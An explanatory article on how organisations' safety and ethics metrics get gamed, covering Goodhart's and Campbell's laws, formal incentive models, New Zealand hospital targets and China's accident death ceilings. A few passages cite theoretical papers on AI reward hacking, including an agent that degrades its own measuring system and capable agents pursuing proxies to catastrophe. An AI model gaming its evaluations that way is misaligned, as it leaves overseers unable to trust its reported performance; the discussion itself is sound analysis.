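# Preventing metric gaming when organisations measure ethics or safety performance

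## What counts as gaming a safety or ethics metric?

Metric gaming means improving a performance figure in ways that do not serve the figure's purpose. Social scientists have described it in banks, police departments, schools and factories since at least the 1950s. Organisations that judge their safety or ethics by numbers, such as injury counts, audit results or staff surveys, are especially exposed to it because much of their aim is to prevent accidents and misconduct, and they cannot directly count events that did not happen.

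Suppose a chemical company pays the manager of one plant a bonus if the plant records no more than twelve injuries in a year, down from twenty the year before. The company wants fewer people to get hurt. That is its *goal*, and it would still be the goal if nobody could count injuries. The injuries that somebody writes down are a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the goal. Because the company collects the count regularly and judges the plant by it, the count is also a *metric*, and twelve is a *target*, a level that the manager earns a reward for reaching. The *stakes* are what the manager stands to gain or lose by the number, here the bonus and perhaps the next promotion. In the vocabulary of economics the company, which sets the metric, is the *principal*, and the manager, whom it judges, is the *agent*. (The roles stack. The manager will probably lean on the shift supervisors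 in turn, and is then a principal too.)

At the end of the year the count is twelve and the company pays, but it cannot tell from the count alone whether fewer people got hurt. The count is the number of injuries multiplied by the share of them that reach the log. Suppose 25 people got hurt last year and four in five of the injuries reached the log, which gives last year's count of twenty. This year's twelve could mean that only 15 people got hurt and the same share of injuries reached the log, or that 25 people got hurt again and just under half of the injuries did. The manager can influence both the number of injuries and the share that reach the log, and the share is usually much easier to change.

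### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The most famous statement of the problem comes from monetary policy, in an episode that did not begin with falsified figures. In 1971 the Bank of England gave up direct ceilings on bank lending and tried to steer credit through interest rates and other market mechanisms. Charles Goodhart, then one of the Bank's monetary economists, gives an insider's account in *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014). The Bank was confident partly because research, including Goodhart's, had found a stable statistical relationship between incomes, interest rates and the amount of money people chose to hold. By 1973 that relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart later attributed much of the breakdown to the reform itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. *Problems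 of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the original paper on the episode, describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Other central banks were having similar trouble. Each had targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed, and the failures seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart recalls that this pattern prompted a remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The remark was a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine relationships, not flukes in the data, and that these relationships depend heavily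 on the institutions in force when the figures were collected.

Most people know a different sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Sources disagree about who it comes from, and David Manheim, who writes on the design of metrics, has given both answers. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) credits Marilyn Strathern, while the later journal article, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), credits Keith Hoskin, with the wording "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The publication dates mostly settle the question, with Hoskin the source of the idea in this form and Strathern the source of the popular wording. Hoskin published his version in 1996, in a chapter on the history of accountability. Strathern, an anthropologist, published the familiar one a year later in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the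 auditing of British universities that lists Hoskin's chapter in its references.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a related idea in a different way, and probably sooner, since versions of it date from 1969. Campbell's law, in its best-known form from the mid-1970s, combines two claims. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. Campbell admitted that the supporting evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

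These statements make different claims. Goodhart's law is about inference. A relationship observed before an authority tries to use it for control may not hold afterwards. This can happen without anyone cheating, as when a saver moves money to a bank with a better rate. Campbell's law is about how people behave under pressure, and it is a matter of degree, so higher stakes should bring more corruption. The popular sentence is stronger than Goodhart's own because it uses "ceases" instead of "will tend to", which allowed for exceptions.

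Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that logged injuries at the chemical plant will track real danger as they did last year once the bonus is in place. Campbell's law raises the further worry that the bonus will make the plant more dangerous, for instance because workers learn not to report injuries, so nobody repairs what caused them.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that later writers have read Goodhart's law far more broadly than its original wording, and they separate several mechanisms behind it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems, uses the names Goodhart and Campbell for a simpler division. In its "Goodhart regime", the agent moves effort from unmeasured to measured work but leaves the measuring system alone, so measuring more can help. In its "Campbell regime", the agent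 degrades the measuring system itself, and adding measures may be self-defeating. The paper's claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures, and the labels fit the history only loosely, but the division is useful for sorting what people do to metrics.

### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming means improving a metric by means that do not serve the goal. It need not involve breaking a rule, and people who game a metric often have a respectable defence. Around 1970, private contractors gave extra lessons to struggling pupils in Texarkana, in the United States, and were paid according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. They turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. In Campbell's retelling, they argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. But the schools had hired them so that children would learn something, and the score was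 only the metric. If the score had been the goal, no way of raising it could have counted as gaming.

The mildest kind of gaming is moving effort to what is counted. The plant manager can take two technicians off the inspection of pressure vessels, where a failure is rare and unlikely to show in this year's figure, and have them work on preventing the slips and cut fingers that make up most of the injury log. A compliance department measured by the share of staff who finish an ethics course can spend its days chasing the last few people while complaints go unread. This kind of gaming is also the hardest to condemn, because the plant's floors really are safer and the company did ask for fewer injuries. The manager has failed the goal, and gamed the metric, if the uncounted risk has grown by more than the counted risk has shrunk, which may take years to find out.

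Agents can also reclassify events into categories that the metric does not count. They may record a cut that needed stitches as first aid, or log an employee's report of a bribe as a "commercial query" so that it is not counted as an ethics complaint. This is convenient because there is nearly always a borderline classification that somebody could defend. Campbell cites reports that American police moved offences into less serious classes during President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime.

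Choosing easier cases or more favourable timing can make a metric misleading even when every entry is accurate. The manager gives the most dangerous maintenance job to a contractor whose injuries appear in another company's log, or postpones it until January, after the bonus year has closed. A clothing brand that publishes its suppliers' pass rate in labour inspections can send inspectors to its best factories or avoid the months when everyone is working overtime. One of Campbell's examples is an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as creaming.

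The remaining kind of gaming is falsifying records, by recording something that did not happen or omitting something that did. A supervisor signs for an inspection nobody made, or talks an injured worker out of reporting. An ethics officer backdates declarations of conflicts of interest, or a team leader fills in the anonymous culture survey on the team's behalf. Omitting an event is generally less risky for the falsifier than inventing one. Campbell observed that when police fail to record a citizen's complaint, the evasion is hard to check because no independent record of complaints exists.

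The two regimes from the AI paper help show why the kind of gaming matters. If the manager has only moved effort around, the injury log is still accurate, and a second metric for vessel inspections would help somewhat. But the log becomes less accurate if the manager is reclassifying or suppressing injuries, and someone who misreports injuries can misreport inspections too.

### Error, bad metrics and real improvement

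Many wrong numbers don't come from gaming. A clerk who miscodes injuries by accident will make some mistakes that raise the count and some that lower it. Even a consistent error, such as a confusing form that leads everyone to leave out minor burns, has no reason to grow when a bonus is tied to the count. Errors that make the reward more likely, and that begin or worsen when the stakes rise, are grounds for suspecting gaming, though they don't prove it.

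A badly chosen metric fails even when everyone acts in good faith. A plant can count cuts and falls honestly and still learn little about its risk of an explosion, and that is the fault of the principal who chose the metric. Manheim distinguishes measures that fit the true goal poorly from systems that promote cheating, by which he means explicit rule-breaking. Gaming also includes behaviour that breaks no explicit rule, and a poor metric invites it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The teacher has made a design error by mistaking a sign of learning for a cause of it. The students who then ask pointless questions are gaming the metric. The principal needs a better metric to fix the design error, and may also need safeguards, since even a good metric leaves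 some room for gaming.

In real improvement, the metric and the goal move together for the same reason. For example, a manager puts guards on the cutting machines, so fewer people get cut and the log contains fewer injuries. Gaming is defined by how the metric was changed, so a single figure can reflect both gaming and real improvement. If the injury count fell by eight, five of those might be due to the machine guards and three to a supervisor who discouraged reports.

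The principal may also benefit when an agent games a metric. Goodhart notes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not act on manipulation they notice, so that they can claim success. The chemical company's directors may have the same motive if they have promised their investors fewer injuries.

### Measuring to learn and measuring to judge

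Engineers who count injuries to find out which staircase needs a handrail have no reason to fudge the count, since they would only mislead themselves. When the same count decides a bonus, the people who supply it have a stake in the result. The difference is even clearer with reports of near misses (accidents that almost happened). A rise in reports is welcome to someone trying to learn, because it means more hazards have come to light, but to someone grading the plant it looks like safety is getting worse. A rise in calls to an ethics hotline can be read in the same two ways.

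Campbell's favourite illustration was Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the vote count, even though votes were counted with elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought the best explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Campbell also advised researchers to evaluate policies and programmes but refuse to evaluate individual people, partly on moral grounds and partly because staff can sabotage an evaluation, and will try to if their careers depend on it.

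A promise to use figures only for learning may not persuade people to supply them. In 1969 the British Treasury wanted to know how much credit the banks had promised their customers but not yet paid out, and asked the Bank of England to collect the data. According to an internal Bank note quoted by Goodhart, the banks' chief executives called the statistics valueless as a forecast and were "extremely suspicious" that collecting them would lead almost at once to official control of the totals. John Fforde, a senior official at the Bank, believed there was a good intellectual case for having the information so long as direct controls were not going to follow. The banks still refused, and Goodhart concludes that their suspicion was right. Although no target existed yet, the prospect of one was enough to make the banks withhold the figures, so the distinction between learning and judging depends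 as much on what the people being measured expect as on what those collecting the figures intend.

### The main safeguards

Manheim lists most of the remedies that people have proposed.

- *Opacity* is deliberate uncertainty for the agent about what the principal will measure or how it will weigh the results, and a secret metric is its extreme form.
- In *post hoc choice*, a close relative of secrecy, the principal picks the metric only after the agents have acted.
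- *Rotation* replaces a metric, or the items within it, at intervals, so that tricks people have learned for the old version stop working.
- *Randomisation* lets chance decide what the principal measures, when, where or with what weight.
- *Independent checks* have someone with no stake in the figure compare it with another record or with the facts on the ground.
- *Several measures* used together pull behaviour in different directions, which makes it harder to game all of them at once.
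- *Human judgement*, such as assessment by peers, can pick up what a formula misses.
- *Lower stakes* weaken the motive, for example by making the metric a minimum standard instead of a quantity to maximise.
- *Not measuring* removes the metric altogether, and its counterpart in public life is the *withheld statistic*, a figure that an authority declines to collect or to publish.

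## Why does a measure lose its value once people are rewarded for it?

Which of these safeguards can help depends on why a metric has stopped tracking its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial one requires an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. Most of the examples below use a safety score on which higher is better, such as an audit mark, because the arithmetic is easier to follow than with injury counts.

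### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism is ordinary luck. Suppose a site's score M is its true safety G plus random noise, which comes from things like which auditor turned up and what the weather did that month. Across the company's sites, true safety and noise are independent, both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and each has a variance of 1. The company gives its annual safety award to a site that scored 4 points above the average. The best estimate of how safe that site really is, compared with the average, is its score multiplied by true safety's share of the total variance:

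expected G = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

So half of the winning margin is safety and half is luck. Only about one site in 430 would score that high, and doing so usually takes both. If nothing changes at the winning site, next year's score will probably be about 2, and the directors may think something went wrong. The worst site, which gets a stern visit from head office, will tend to improve next year whether or not the visit helped. More precise audits would reduce the problem. If the noise had a variance of a quarter, the winner's expected true value would be 3.2 instead of 2. But Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental because picking the top scorer on any inexact metric also picks some noise.

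The extremal mechanism appears when selection pushes a metric outside the range in which anyone checked it. Suppose that, among plants giving each worker between five and twenty hours of safety training a year, those that give more have fewer accidents. Head office starts ranking plants by training hours, and the top plant gives 150. The benefits of training may level off, so a straight line fitted to the old data would greatly overestimate safety at 150 hours. There may also be a change of regime beyond some threshold, where so many people are in the classroom that the crews on the floor are short-handed, and more training goes with more danger. In the simple model, true safety equals the metric plus one constant below the threshold and the metric plus a different constant above it. Both problems can occur even if nobody cheats and the training is excellent.

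In the causal mechanism, the principal acts on a correlation and thereby changes it. Suppose plants with tidy workshops have fewer accidents because careful supervisors produce both. If the company sends cleaners to every plant, the workshops get tidier but the accidents continue. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, which means setting the metric directly, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A principal can also intervene partway along the chain from goal to metric. If danger sets off alarms, and alarms cause the shutdowns that the company counts, making the alarms less sensitive lowers the count without reducing the danger. A metric can also lose its value because a policy worked. If the company gives every plant a careful supervisor, tidiness and safety both improve, but the remaining differences in tidiness between plants have other causes and no longer predict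 accidents.

The adversarial mechanism can operate even if nobody has offered a reward. Suppose head office funds the projects with the best safety review scores, and each score is the project's true safety plus the quality of its paperwork. A manager who wants certain favourites funded puts forward those with excellent paperwork. The manager's preferences are unrelated to paperwork quality across all projects, but the favourites are over-represented among funded projects.

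Rewards add a further problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In their model, the reward leads the agent to pursue the principal's metric alongside the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the principal had ignored, perhaps because it had always been constant, and changes it. At the chemical plant, that cause is the share of injuries that are logged, which the company had no reason to think about while it stayed constant.

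### Where the effort goes

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), models how rewards redirect an agent's effort among several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. Its leading example is schoolteachers paid by test scores, who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. The plant manager's choice between preventing slips and inspecting pressure vessels has the same structure.

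If preventing slips were the manager's only task, the company would pay more for it the more valuable it was, and less if the measure was noisy, since a noisy measure makes the manager's income risky. With two tasks, the right rate of pay also depends on how much inspection the company loses. Leaving risk aside, the best rate for slip prevention is

rate = B₁ − B₂ × s

where B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of slip prevention, B₂ is the value of one more unit of vessel inspection, and s is the amount of inspection the manager gives up for each extra unit of slip prevention. If the values are 1 and 2 and s is 0.3, the company should pay 0.4, less than half of what the slip prevention is worth on its own. If s is 0.5 it should pay nothing. But s can also be negative, when doing one task makes the other easier. A manager who walks the floor looking for trip hazards may notice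 a corroded valve on the way. With s at −0.3 the best rate is 1.6, so rewarding the measured task is an even better idea than it looked.

The extreme case is a manager who cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided. The manager then earns something for an hour on slips and nothing for an hour on vessels, so any positive bonus rate moves every hour to slips. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder gives these no attention. The most efficient contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

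That result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks. If the builder would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed sum would buy nothing. The assumption seems reasonable for most safety staff, since few would stop inspecting vessels just because they weren't paid per vessel. The model also fits a contrast the paper reports in fast food. People who ran franchised outlets typically paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets usually had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A strong sales bonus might have led those managers to neglect parts of the business that are hard to value, although the contrast could have other explanations.

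A more precise metric can still reward the wrong actions. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the incentives will generally fall short of the ideal even for an agent who is indifferent to risk, so noise cannot be the whole problem. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties: risk, which is the part of the result that the agent can't control, and distortion, which is the mismatch between the actions that raise the metric and the actions that serve the goal. An audit of the whole plant by whichever inspector is free might be noisy but not very distorted. The injury log of a very large plant might barely fluctuate from year to year and still be badly distorted, because preventing an explosion earns almost no credit.

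### A worked example of gaming

Gaming can go into the same kind of model as one more task. Let a plant's score rise by

a + g

where a is real safety effort and g is gaming, both counted from the level the manager would have chosen without a reward. The company pays b for each point. Both kinds of effort get harder the more of them the manager does, and the total cost to the manager is a²/2 + cg²/2. The number c is the difficulty of gaming relative to real work, so a low c means that gaming is easy. The manager picks a and g to maximise

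b(a + g) − a²/2 − cg²/2

One more unit of real effort earns b and costs a, so the manager continues until a = b. One more unit of gaming earns b and costs cg, so the manager stops at g = b/c. The score goes up by b + b/c in total, and the real share of that gain is c/(1 + c). With a reward of 2 per point, three plants that differ only in how hard gaming is would look like this:

| Difficulty of gaming (c) | Real effort (a) | Gaming (g) | Reported gain | Real share of the gain |
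|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | one third |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | one half |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | four fifths |

All three plants have improved by the same amount, but the one where gaming is easiest reports more than twice the gain of the one where it is hardest. A head office that compared the reported gains would probably send people to learn from the plant where gaming is easiest.

The reward still raises real effort by 2 everywhere. The size of the reward does not affect the real share, because b cancels out. Doubling the reward doubles both real effort and gaming. This result depends on the particular cost curves and would not hold for all others. Suppose that gaming also carries a fixed cost F, such as the risk of losing one's job, which applies however little the manager games. Gaming is worth b²/2c to the manager, who will game only if that is greater than F, so gaming starts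 abruptly once the reward is large enough. With this fixed cost, higher stakes do lower the real share, as Campbell's law would suggest.

The table assumes that an hour spent on gaming does not make real work any harder, so gaming never crowds out real work. In most safety teams it does, because their hours are limited. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and cannot work overtime. Before the bonus, it spends all 40 hours fixing hazards, and each hour adds one point, so its score is 40. After the bonus is introduced, the team discovers that it can also raise its score by working on the records, for example by disputing classifications. Spending h hours on the records adds 8√h points, so the first hour adds 8 and each later hour adds less. The team moves hours to the records until one more hour there would add only one point, the same as an hour spent fixing hazards. This happens at 16 hours.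 The team now gets 24 points from fixing hazards and 32 from the records, so its score is 56, which is 40% higher than before even though it does 40% less real work.

Even a tiny bonus would do this, because the team in the example does not care how it spends its time. A team that cared about the hazards themselves would move fewer hours, and might move hardly any if the bonus were small enough.

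### Cut-offs and promotions

In these examples every point earns the same reward, but many targets have a cut-off. The manager of the chemical plant gets the bonus at twelve injuries and nothing at thirteen. A manager with thirteen injuries can therefore gain the whole bonus by keeping one out of the log, while a manager with nine or twenty would gain nothing by it. If the company ran a hundred similar plants, it would find what economists call bunching, with a cluster of results at or just below twelve and suspiciously few at thirteen and fourteen.

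Hospital emergency departments record how long each patient stays, which makes them a good place to look for gaming. In 2009 New Zealand's government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of four hospitals for a spike in stays ending just before the limit. It measured the spike among patients who went on to be admitted, as the percentage whose recorded stay ended in the last quarter of an hour before the limit, minus the average for the quarter-hours on either side. In 2009 only one hospital, which had set itself a six-hour target the year before, had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 three of the hospitals had spikes of around 4 percentage points and the fourth had one of more than 8. Some of this came from staff recording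 that patients had left when they had not, or moving them to short-stay units to avoid missing the target. But a spike can also include patients whom staff really did move through faster, since staff have the most reason to hurry just before a cut-off.

Bonuses are paid once, but a promotion can put someone in charge of other people's safety for years. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, studied agents who differ in two respects. One is their natural action, meaning what they would do if nothing depended on it, and the other is their gaming ability, meaning how cheaply they can push the observed action above that level. As the stakes rise, what the agents do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), uses a formula that, with one constant set to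 1, is simply

score = natural level + stakes × gaming ability

Suppose managers' natural safety performance and gaming ability are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The company promotes a manager whose score is two standard deviations above average. If the stakes are 0.5, that manager is on average 1.8 points better than the typical manager at safety and 0.9 points better at gaming. If the stakes are 2, the average advantage in safety falls to 0.9 points and the advantage in gaming rises to 1.8, so promoted managers are still safer than their peers but stand out mainly for gaming.

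Gaming makes a score less informative only if managers differ in their ability to game it. If everyone were equally good at it, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. Gaming would also do little harm if the managers who were best at safety could raise their scores most easily, because a high score would still identify them. Frankel and Kartik point out that manipulation need not destroy any information in settings like that. Where it does, they recommend giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify, which is one way to lower the stakes.

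### When a proxy stays useful

The popular version of Goodhart's law does not always hold. In the safety award example, a site that scores 4 points above the average is on average 2 points safer, and a site that scores 8 points above is on average 4 points safer, so sites with higher scores are still safer on average. Several recent papers examine when this holds more generally. They treat the metric as the goal plus an error, and study what happens to the goal as the principal selects more and more extreme values of the metric.

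Much depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. Height has light tails, so nobody is ten times taller than average, whereas wealth has heavy tails, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average. If errors in a safety score have light tails, a site is very unlikely to get an enormous score unless it is also very safe. If they have heavy tails, the most likely explanation for an enormous score is one enormous error. Differences in strictness between auditors probably produce light-tailed errors, while a supervisor who can quickly fabricate a year of inspection records may produce heavy-tailed ones.

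In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper mainly about training language models, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results for both cases when the goal and the error are independent. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value falls back to the average, so choosing the very best scores is no better than choosing at random.

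Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four.

- With *no Goodhart effect*, the metric stays correlated with the goal even among the top scorers, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- In the *benign* form the correlation fades away among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- In the *weak* form the goal gets stuck somewhere below its maximum.
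- In the *strong* form the goal falls to its minimum.

The safety award is a benign case. Among sites with extremely high scores, the score is little help in telling which is safest, but as a group they are very safe. (The terms are not settled. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, uses "strong" for any case in which pushing the metric further makes the goal worse.)

Earlier proofs mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for safety figures because dangerous sites have more to hide. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. They show that when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome remains benign however the two are related. But they also construct an example where the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The strong form appears in that example, and the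 goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. So when the error depends on the goal, the thickness of the error's tail is not enough to predict the outcome.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for how selective a principal can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, which most safety managers would probably be very pleased with, it can be counter-productive to select anything narrower than the top 49%. A correlation of 0.99 allows the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are much looser when goal and error both follow bell curves. The paper's rough formula for that case allows the top 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top one in 50 billion at 0.99.

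The same paper includes a simulation of an algorithm that recommends content, in which the metric underestimates how addictive the content is. The metric and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the best metric scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. In the paper's worst case, the errors have the same variance and an average of zero at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most common where the goal is worst. Selecting strictly enough on the metric then makes the expected outcome arbitrarily bad. A company whose most dangerous sites were also the most likely to fake a perfect record would have a similar problem, though the harm would be limited.

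These theorems take the distribution of errors as given. In an organisation, the reward gives people a reason to create new errors, so the distribution changes after the principal has studied it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such feedback tends to produce heavy tails, but they call part of their discussion speculative. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players out of their model. The benign result is therefore most believable where the metric's errors are unintentional. Where people can create errors deliberately, the effort gaming takes and the competition for working hours probably matter more than the shape of the error distribution.

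The amount of pressure on a measure also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, presents a result called Goldilocks' Law. If an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on the present situation, however little information about the true goal the principal can convey. But a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. A plant manager is nowhere near capable enough for the second part of the result to apply.

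Hospital targets also suggest that a metric can do good even when people game it. England gave hospitals strong incentives to keep emergency department visits under four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching of visit lengths around that limit to estimate that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Admitting a patient can simply be a way to meet the limit, but mortality fell by 14%.

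Tenbensel and colleagues concluded that gaming of New Zealand's six-hour target increased after the target had already produced its real improvements in how hospitals handled patients. Over the same years, hospitals added or enlarged short-stay units, which gave staff somewhere to put patients who were about to exceed the limit. As in the worked example, the easy real improvements had run out while gaming was getting easier, so the recorded times were probably a better guide to patients' care in the target's first year or two than by 2012.

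## How are safety figures gamed, and how can gaming be told from real improvement?

When China's central government began judging provincial officials by the number of people who died in accidents, the figures showed clear signs of gaming. This happened even though deaths should be much harder to alter in the records than hospital departure times, which staff can change with a few keystrokes, because each body has to be accounted for.

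### China's death ceilings

In January 2004, after a run of severe and well-publicised accidents, China's highest administrative authority, the State Council, called for safety targets at national and lower levels. The following month the State Administration of Work Safety, the national regulator, announced "death ceilings" for the provinces. Each ceiling was the largest number of accidental deaths a province could report for the year without missing its target. Separate ceilings covered coal mining, agriculture, railways, roads, fires and other categories, and another covered all accidental deaths. The 2004 ceilings were meant to cut deaths nationally by 2.5%, with more cuts to follow. The regulator collected figures from the provinces every quarter and published them with the ceilings in the *People's Daily*.

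*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) explains that exceeding a ceiling would hold back the promotion of provincial officials. Many provinces passed this pressure down through "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made the promotion of local officials depend on meeting a local ceiling. Guangdong adopted the first such rule in 2005, and by June 2015, 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had one.

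The programme appeared to succeed, with reported deaths falling by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8% a year. To see how provinces had met their targets, Fisman and Wang divided reported deaths by the ceiling for each province, year and category. A ratio of 0.9 means a province finished 10% below its ceiling, and a ratio above 1 means it missed the target.

They then applied a density test devised by the economist Justin McCrary. If officials can't control the exact number of deaths, a province with a ceiling of 1,300 should be almost as likely to finish the year on 1,301 as on 1,300. The test fits one smooth curve to the results below the ceiling and another to the results above it, then compares the heights of the two curves at the ceiling. The heights should be roughly equal if nobody is steering the results. For total accidental deaths, the estimated difference in the logarithms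 of the heights was −2.72, which means that results just above the ceiling were about one-fifteenth as common as results just below it. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

The other seven categories examined also had a significant break at the ceiling. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, where deaths are probably hardest to conceal or reclassify.

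The timing of the break also suggests gaming. Fisman and Wang repeated the analysis with the deaths that provinces had reported by the end of September and found no significant break at three-quarters of the annual ceiling, except in coal, where many provinces were already close to the full-year ceiling. In the other categories, the break appeared only in the last three months of the year, when officials knew how many more deaths they could report without exceeding the ceiling.

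Officials could keep a road death out of the count by delaying it. According to a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, a road accident victim counted towards the road ceiling only if they died within seven days. Later deaths were classed as natural. Officials close to the ceiling in December therefore had a reason to pay for a week of intensive care, which may have saved a few people but would often only have changed the category in which they died. The classification of workplace deaths was also open to interpretation. In October 2007 the regulator issued a note clarifying, for example, that deaths at unlicensed firms counted, but the note had no legal force. Interviewed for the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman said that the study did not claim deaths had gone unreported, only that officials had found some margin on which to "fudge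 the numbers".

The break at the ceiling probably reveals only part of the under-reporting, because a province that left out the same share of deaths every month would not create a break. China reported about 7.6 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2005, half the American rate, and a workplace death rate almost identical to the American one. Fisman and Wang consider this implausible for countries at such different levels of development, and take it as a sign of large-scale under-reporting from the programme's earliest years.

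Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out that the fall in deaths reflected a real improvement, because they had no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending. A province could have cut its deaths substantially through better enforcement and then adjusted its reported count slightly to get under its ceiling. But it is difficult to explain without some adjustment how provinces finished just under their ceilings so reliably. The average province reported about 3,000 deaths a year, or 740 a quarter, and chance alone would typically move a quarterly total of that size by 27 or more in either direction. Inspections and mine closures are too blunt to control the total that precisely.

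There is some evidence that the programme also saved lives. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) compared worker death rates at listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013. The rates were two to three times as high at companies with a top executive who had held a high government post. Where officials' promotion depended on safety targets, death rates were lower, mainly at these connected companies. A likely explanation is that regulators who had been leaving connected companies alone now had a reason to enforce the rules. But the provinces chose whether and when to adopt the promotion rules, so Fisman and Wang call the result suggestive.

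Outsiders can no longer repeat the analysis on newer figures, because the regulator stopped publishing deaths and ceilings at the end of 2011. Fisman and Wang obtained the year-end figures for 2012 on request, and learned that the regulator had not collected any for the third quarter of that year because of a Communist Party congress. After 2012 no more figures became public, although the ceilings were still in force when Fisman and Wang wrote. They add that the programme may not have failed from the central government's point of view. If its main aim was to limit public discontent, a yearly fall in reported deaths would have served that aim well, whether or not fewer people were dying in the mines and on the roads.

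### Luck and under-reporting in injury rates

Few companies have enough deaths to judge anyone by, so most count injuries. The usual American figure is the total recordable incident rate, which covers any work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to days off or a change of duties:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 3 means three injuries a year for every hundred workers. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, assess managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked.

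Many injuries are missing from safety figures because the injured person doesn't report them. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to managers or to workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for people hurt at work. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 91% figure is the share of nursing home workers with low back pain who had not made a compensation claim. The 20% figure comes from a study that asked carpentry apprentices about injuries over their whole working lives. In another study, about half of trainee surgeons had not reported needlestick injuries. Workers' reasons included fear, the time it takes to report, not knowing how, and the belief that getting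 hurt was part of the job.

Only some of these reasons involve gaming. A surgeon who can't be bothered to fill in a form after a needlestick injury isn't trying to improve the hospital's figures. The share of injuries that get recorded can also change without anyone intending to deceive. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found that injuries to people in insecure jobs were less likely to be recorded. A plant's recorded injury rate might therefore fall simply because it replaced permanent staff with temporary workers.

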